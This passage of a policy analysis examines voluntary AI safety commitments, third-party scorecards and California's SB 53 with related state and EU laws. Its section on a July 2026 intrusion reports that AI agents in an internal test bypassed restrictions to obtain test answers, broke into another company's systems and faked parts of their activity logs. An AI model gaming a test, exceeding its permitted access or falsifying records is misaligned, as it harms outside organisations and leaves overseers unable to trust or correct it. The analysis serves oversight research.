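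The accord therefore produces reports for a company's own board. None of the four layers is a report to the public or a regulator.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have the board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all the December deadlines by appointing people and announcing a plan, which would change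 its procedures but not necessarily its practice.

Companies also face no penalty for missing their commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

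Critics doubt that companies will police themselves strictly. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

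Each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, and the accord has no provision for repeating the auditors' tests. The board committee may want accurate reports, but it represents the company that pays for them.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

The 2023 commitments had no monitoring, so Wang and colleagues did their own. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question that uses the commitments' wording. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

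A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it did what it promised, and 0 otherwise. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To score 1 on that indicator, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole group discussed the rest.

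OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. The average was about 53%, though the abstract gives 54%, the results section gives 53.3%, and the individual scores as printed average 52.5%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. None scored any points on the promise to support initiatives that help citizens understand the technology.

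Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero and none received full marks. The abstract gives an average of 17% and the results section 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits these scores. The remaining five companies could have met at most two of the three indicators each, which would make the average about 21% at most.

One of these indicators shows how silence affects a score. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights from their own staff as well as from outsiders, and the indicator measures whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic's published security standard mentions one, so Anthropic scored 1. The other fifteen companies scored 0. A company that employed twenty people to watch for staff copying the weights, but kept this secret so that a thief could not plan around them, would score the same 0 as a company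 that employed nobody to do so. Neither would have broken a promise to publish, because the companies made no such promise about security.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a fair argument for more openness, but the 17% measures what companies publish about their security, which may be very different from how well they protect the weights.

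Other indicators err in the companies' favour. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound, although only eight of the sixteen make models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen scored for joining a forum to share information, but only seven scored for using it to share information about risks.

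The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference comes from which companies signed early rather than from any effect of signing.

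### Scores for frameworks and for openness

Safety frameworks should give readers more specific claims to check than the 2023 commitments did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

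Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" can be well above any company's own score. If one company has excellent thresholds and no audits, and another has the reverse, each might score 30%, but a company that copied both strengths would score 60%. The gap between the median score and the ceiling was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling was 75%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting measures that a competitor has already shown to be practical.

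Many of the low scores come from vague wording. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often set thresholds using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For major decisions such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something, so these frameworks work much like the empty report in the deterrence model.

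Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks help companies develop their own risk management more than they help outsiders hold the companies to account. Their study scores whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it, a limitation that favours the companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to cover conduct. For the summer edition, the institute collected public documents, test results and answers to its own survey until 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators, including participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework and compliance with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

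*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies' openness on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. No 2026 edition appears to be out yet.

Some of that fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition revised the indicators and scored several companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. If nine companies score 50 in both years and three newcomers score 10, the average drops from 50 to 40 although no company has become more secretive. Comparing each company's scores over time removes the effect of newcomers, but not of the revised indicators. AI21 Labs, for example, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

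### Who chooses the criteria

The same company can look good or bad depending on the scorecard. Anthropic received 80% from Wang and colleagues, 34% from Stelling and colleagues and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the top six for the White House commitments but finished in the middle of the 2025 transparency index.

These differences arise partly because the scorers assess different things. A company can publish evidence for most of what it promised in 2023 and still have a framework far weaker than a nuclear operator's. The scorers' views on AI policy also influence what they count.

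The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and in October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its indicators for scoring companies include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed that statement. A company that thinks the prohibition is a mistake therefore loses credit for disagreeing, however careful it is with its own models.

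SaferAI, the non-profit that studied the frameworks, uses criteria from a risk management proposal that its researchers helped write. Wang and colleagues favour public disclosure and score companies entirely on public documents. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead author of the first transparency index, which inspired their method.

Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score, and SaferAI published its reasoning and quotations for all 780 of its scores, so a reader who rejects a criterion can leave it out and recalculate the result. The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to recalculate because its reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators and the institute publishes only the average of their grades.

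### What followed the promises

The best evidence that a commitment changed anything is when companies published their frameworks. Only three of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had published one before the Seoul summit: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit began. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others followed in early February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. No law then required a framework, so the deadline is the most plausible reason for the timing.

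The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index allow a rough comparison between those that signed at Seoul and those that did not.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework before Seoul | Framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
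| Z.ai | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not a full one |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Four companies had no framework when they signed, and two of them had published one by June 2026. The two companies that never signed had not published one. This is consistent with signing having a modest effect, but the sample is tiny. The two companies that published are American and the two that never signed are Chinese, so differences between their home countries could explain the result equally well. The table also shows that a company could ignore the Paris deadline for more than a year without a penalty.

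xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date in May 2025 and published the final framework in August.

Reports on individual models also arrived late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on the model until about three weeks later, and that first report was short. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with the general release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

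In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a "frontier" model. The version of the voluntary commitments that the White House issued in September 2023 gives this reply some support, since it covers only models more powerful overall than the company's current best. Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" was weaker, because it was the company's most capable model at the time. Both defences relied on the meaning of a word, and no official had the job of deciding whether the companies were right.

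The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped published pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective.

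Anthropic's change in February 2026 is harder to classify. The third version of its framework dropped the promise to stop training more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. The revision replaced the promise with, among other things, a duty to report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders may well learn more from the new reports than they did from the old framework, but the reports do not oblige the company to stop training.

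Kaplan may be right that keeping the promise could make the public less safe, if a pause by one company only lets a less careful rival take the lead. But the company could have raised the same argument when it made the promise, and the argument applies to almost any precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage. A commitment with no penalty is easiest to keep while it requires no sacrifice, and these pledges began to matter only as models approached the thresholds. Platforms similarly cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code before audits began.

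Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them, but they do not recommend a threshold for acceptable change.

### Why the scores cannot isolate a promise's effect

Nearly all the leading American developers signed the commitments, so there is no good comparison group among them. The companies that did not sign differ from the signatories in size, home country and business model. They may also have reacted to what the signatories published, a problem the carbon study also had.

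The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A better grade in 2026 may therefore be a response to new laws rather than to a promise made in 2024. Commercial customers and investors may also have asked for more information.

A company can also raise its score by publishing what the rubric looks for, without changing its practices. Suppose a developer meets 15 of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators, for a score of 50%. If it then publishes a page about an insider threat programme that it has run for years, its score rises to 53.3%, but its model weights are no safer than before. SaferAI gives each company specific suggestions for improving on each criterion, which are as useful to a company that only wants to add the missing sentences as to one that wants to manage its risks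 better.

Companies' scores seem to depend heavily on the effort they put into reporting. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the scorers on their disclosures scored considerably higher. That is a legitimate result for a transparency index, which is meant to encourage the extra disclosure, but the scores should not be read as a measure of safety.

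Scorecards can still help make voluntary reports effective. Few people will read twelve safety frameworks, but a journalist, investor or job applicant can quickly understand a C+ or a failing grade. In the terms of Fung and colleagues, a scorecard fits the disclosure into a reader's decisions. Wang and colleagues cite research on a similar index of technology and telecommunications companies. That research drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

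Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have a reason to overstate the commitment's effect. A record of their practices from before they signed would be more reliable, and part of such a record already exists for the 2026 accord. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits, and it urged Google DeepMind and Meta to introduce independent audits. If all three have outside auditors in January, the appointments at Google and Meta will be better evidence of change than Anthropic's.

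## Frontier AI reporting laws: cases from the first year

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California to fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Companies cannot be fined for breaking the promises they made at AI summits or signed at the White House. The evidence on what has changed comes mainly from one disputed model release, one serious incident that the law did not cover, and the documents that companies have published, and it includes no comparison group.

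### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its reporting duties and all of its penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's archive, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

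A large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prescribe what the framework must say on each subject, so each developer decides how strict its thresholds are.

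| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least yearly | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | State officials with a specific need to know |
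| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other authorities |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any.

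Section 22757.12(d), which creates the periodic duty, requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use but sets no minimum content. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such wording can backfire, because a company that has to report only when it has assessed a risk, with no minimum standard for assessments, has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. Coglianese and Lazer's firm, which would rather not know what its planning might uncover, has the same incentive. SB 53 reduces the danger somewhat by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks and to follow that description, although the developer writes the description itself.

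The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic model reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect a developer or test its models. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers retain outside evaluators, but they removed it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law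 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. These employees may be the state's best source on the confidential summaries, because they are among the few people who know both what the company found and what it wrote.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An early version also required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that this provision was dropped after fierce opposition.

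Illinois kept an independent audit requirement in its law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers will need an audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), no other state had required this.

The trial in Gujarat measured what audits add to reports, but a comparison of Illinois with the other two states probably would not, because the same few companies fall under all three state laws. A company is unlikely to run one safety programme for Illinois and another for California, so an audit in Illinois could also improve the reports that California receives. Researchers could compare each company's public reports from 2027 and 2028, though its models will also have changed by then.

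The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a model report before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks. The developer explains in the report which risks it found, how it reduced them and why it considers the rest acceptable. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The minimum content of these periodic reports is clearer than that of California's summaries. CSIS also finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

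The European Commission can check the information it receives by evaluating models itself. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, along with powers to restrict models' access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). An evaluation would resemble the test purchases in the Temu case, because the regulator would examine the product as well as the company's account of it.

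### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

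OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said Midas had misread it. In OpenAI's interpretation, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this clarification in the safety report released with the model.

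Anyone can read the framework and judge which interpretation is more natural. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Establishing whether the model met OpenAI's own condition is harder. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxies. Midas replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, its legal duty depends on a property it measures itself, using tests it does not consider conclusive.

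The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint has no known outcome. A penalty would require a public lawsuit, but a dropped investigation might never become public, so developers still don't know whether ambiguity is a defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

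The complaint is some evidence in favour of publication, because Midas could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had done only because both the framework and the model's safety report were public. There is less evidence that the law influenced the release. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity beforehand by amending its framework and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, considered the alleged violation embarrassing because the law demands so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

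### Stricter conduct or looser wording

A company can avoid penalties under an enforceable framework by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for four weeks, then cuts the testing to two weeks because a competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer risks criticism if the promise is voluntary, and also a fine if the promise is in its legal framework. But if the developer promises only "appropriate testing" in the framework and puts the four weeks in a separate voluntary policy, it can cut the testing without violating the framework.

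Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two documents. Anthropic separated its two before SB 53 took effect. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where this exceeds or differs from the law.

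OpenAI followed in May 2026, three months after the Midas complaint, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document states that it is OpenAI's framework under the California law and is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI needs under the EU code. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law.

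Putting the more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, separate from the legal framework, looks like a way to keep them out of the Attorney General's reach, and it may have that effect. SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its legal framework, but not differences between that framework and a voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training. The pledge was in its voluntary policy, so the duty to justify the change apparently did not apply, although Anthropic did give its reasons.

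There are also good reasons to keep two documents. Companies face several laws with different definitions, and a separate document lets them address each requirement without rewriting their whole policy. A company may also be willing to write down an ambitious or experimental goal only if missing it is not illegal. If its only document were binding, it might include just what the law requires, and readers would learn less about what it is trying to do.

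The law also places some limits on voluntary policies. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. A company could be liable if it claimed in a voluntary policy to run a test it had never run. But a company that sincerely makes a promise and later abandons it has not necessarily made a false statement.

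So far, there is better evidence that SB 53 changed companies' documents than that it changed their conduct. Anthropic said much of its compliance framework built on practices it had followed for years. It expected the law to matter later, by preventing companies from quietly abandoning such practices when models became more capable or competition intensified. The law may have had more effect on developers that had published little, several of which produced or expanded frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Researchers could test whether companies write more loosely under the law by comparing each company's voluntary and compliance frameworks clause by clause and listing the specific promises that appear only in the voluntary one.

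### An intrusion below the reporting threshold

In July 2026 the incident reporting duty did not cover the kind of event that many people would have expected it to. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents, which had been running on two of its models, one unreleased, during an internal test.

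Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the fourth could plausibly apply.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July intrusion qualify? |
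|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

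Arnold and Llerena examined the last category in July. They thought the models might have used deception, since the models had bypassed restrictions to get the answers to their test. It was not yet clear from public reports whether the models had tried to hide this. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably did not apply.

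The hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack on a real company, but it also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered the intrusion far removed from harm on that scale and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI. Nobody could have known about the faked logs from the first public accounts, which illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection. Officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive, but SB 53 requires a company to report only if it already knows that the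 model was deceptive and dangerous.

The GDPR, by contrast, presumes that companies should report, which produces many trivial notices. California's rule avoids these but lets developers decide, on their own evidence, whether several disputed conditions all apply. State officials could form their own view in this case because the incident was already public, but they would have no chance to dispute a company's decision that a secret incident falls below the threshold.

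The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report either. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have wanted to know, such as how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether it should have anticipated the breach from earlier incidents. They recommend that the law cover more incidents, allow a brief initial notice and give officials the power to demand details later.

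OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that companies will report such incidents without a legal duty. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI was identifying who was responsible for an incident that was already public. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. But in September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not previously been public. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

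Officials had to seek the missing details in other ways. California's Attorney General announced an investigation. A group of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress requested records, with little success. METR and Redwood had more access, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

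The law's periodic duty may have applied where the incident duty did not, because it does not require a catastrophe or deception. The models were in use inside OpenAI, so if the company assessed the catastrophic risk from that use after the intrusion, it had to send the state a summary. Arnold and Llerena expect periodic reports to become more useful as attention shifts from released models to unreleased ones. They cite METR's argument that a regular schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. Quarterly reports would be too slow for an attack in progress, but they could have been soon enough for many of the lessons from July. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI sent a summary or, if it did, whether the summary mentioned the intrusion.

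### OpenAI's request and California's response

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had not supported the bill until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It now wanted the law to apply to models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an incident like the one in July without requiring proof of deception or a catastrophe. The chief executive of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier.

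A company gives up little by asking for a duty to report the kind of incident it has already made public, but monitoring would cost more. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warns that such costs could protect established developers from newer competitors. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that small companies could not afford to comply with rules meant for large ones. SB 53's revenue threshold would limit this effect, because most start-ups earn far less than $500 million a year, but legislators could lower the threshold later. Kimura also accepts that the protections might be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

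Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill also required annual outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so nobody can check how officials would have applied it.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for outside reviewers of AI. One creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out that neither law requires developers to hire these reviewers.

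On 18 September the governor ordered state agencies to study stronger measures (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). These include independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and periodic audits by verifiers placed inside the laboratories. They also include extending the definition of a critical safety incident to a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model. The proposals address both weaknesses revealed in the first year. But the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, so certified verifiers are unlikely to check any reports before then.

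The agencies' recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It would also gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency.

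None of this was law at the start of December. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another order to prepare agencies for them. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised "independent verification" and "full incident reporting". He may have to decide whether to call a special session, which would let the new rules take effect immediately.

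### Trust, verification and confidential filings

The most detailed defence of California's approach appeared in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with a group led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) argues that regulating AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the basis for those practices. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

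*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is strongest for the public documents. Midas found a possible violation by reading them, and legislators learned from the July intrusion that their definition of an incident was too narrow.

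The argument is weaker for verification, because the law barely provides for any. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law gives neither a routine way to check whether a company's conduct matches its framework or risk summary. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". The analysis measures the law against a broad set of principles, some of which, such as the origin of training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk, but its point about audits does not depend on those principles. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

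Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, was more sceptical. At the August hearing she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders can partly check compliance with the public duties by seeing whether a company has published a framework and a report on its latest model, but they cannot check whether it has submitted the periodic summaries.

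The state's reporting portal page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what to file but gives neither the number of filings nor the names of the companies that have filed. A member of the public therefore could not distinguish between a hypothetical developer that sends the state a detailed summary every three months, one that has chosen a yearly schedule and sends a single paragraph, and one that has stopped assessing its internal risks and sends nothing.

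The legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. That reason applies clearly to weak points in a developer's monitoring, but less clearly to basic facts such as who filed and when. The exemption from the public records law covers the reports, but it does not mention the letter in which a developer tells the state that it has chosen a different schedule. A journalist could therefore try to obtain those letters and learn at least which companies had abandoned the three-month interval.

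Secrecy also limits what other officials learn. The law allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not similarly allow it to share the periodic summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may contain the information most relevant to national security, and a state agency has limited power to act on that information.

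From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require a similar report on the periodic summaries. If officials apply the threshold as they did in July, the first report may include no intrusions, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.
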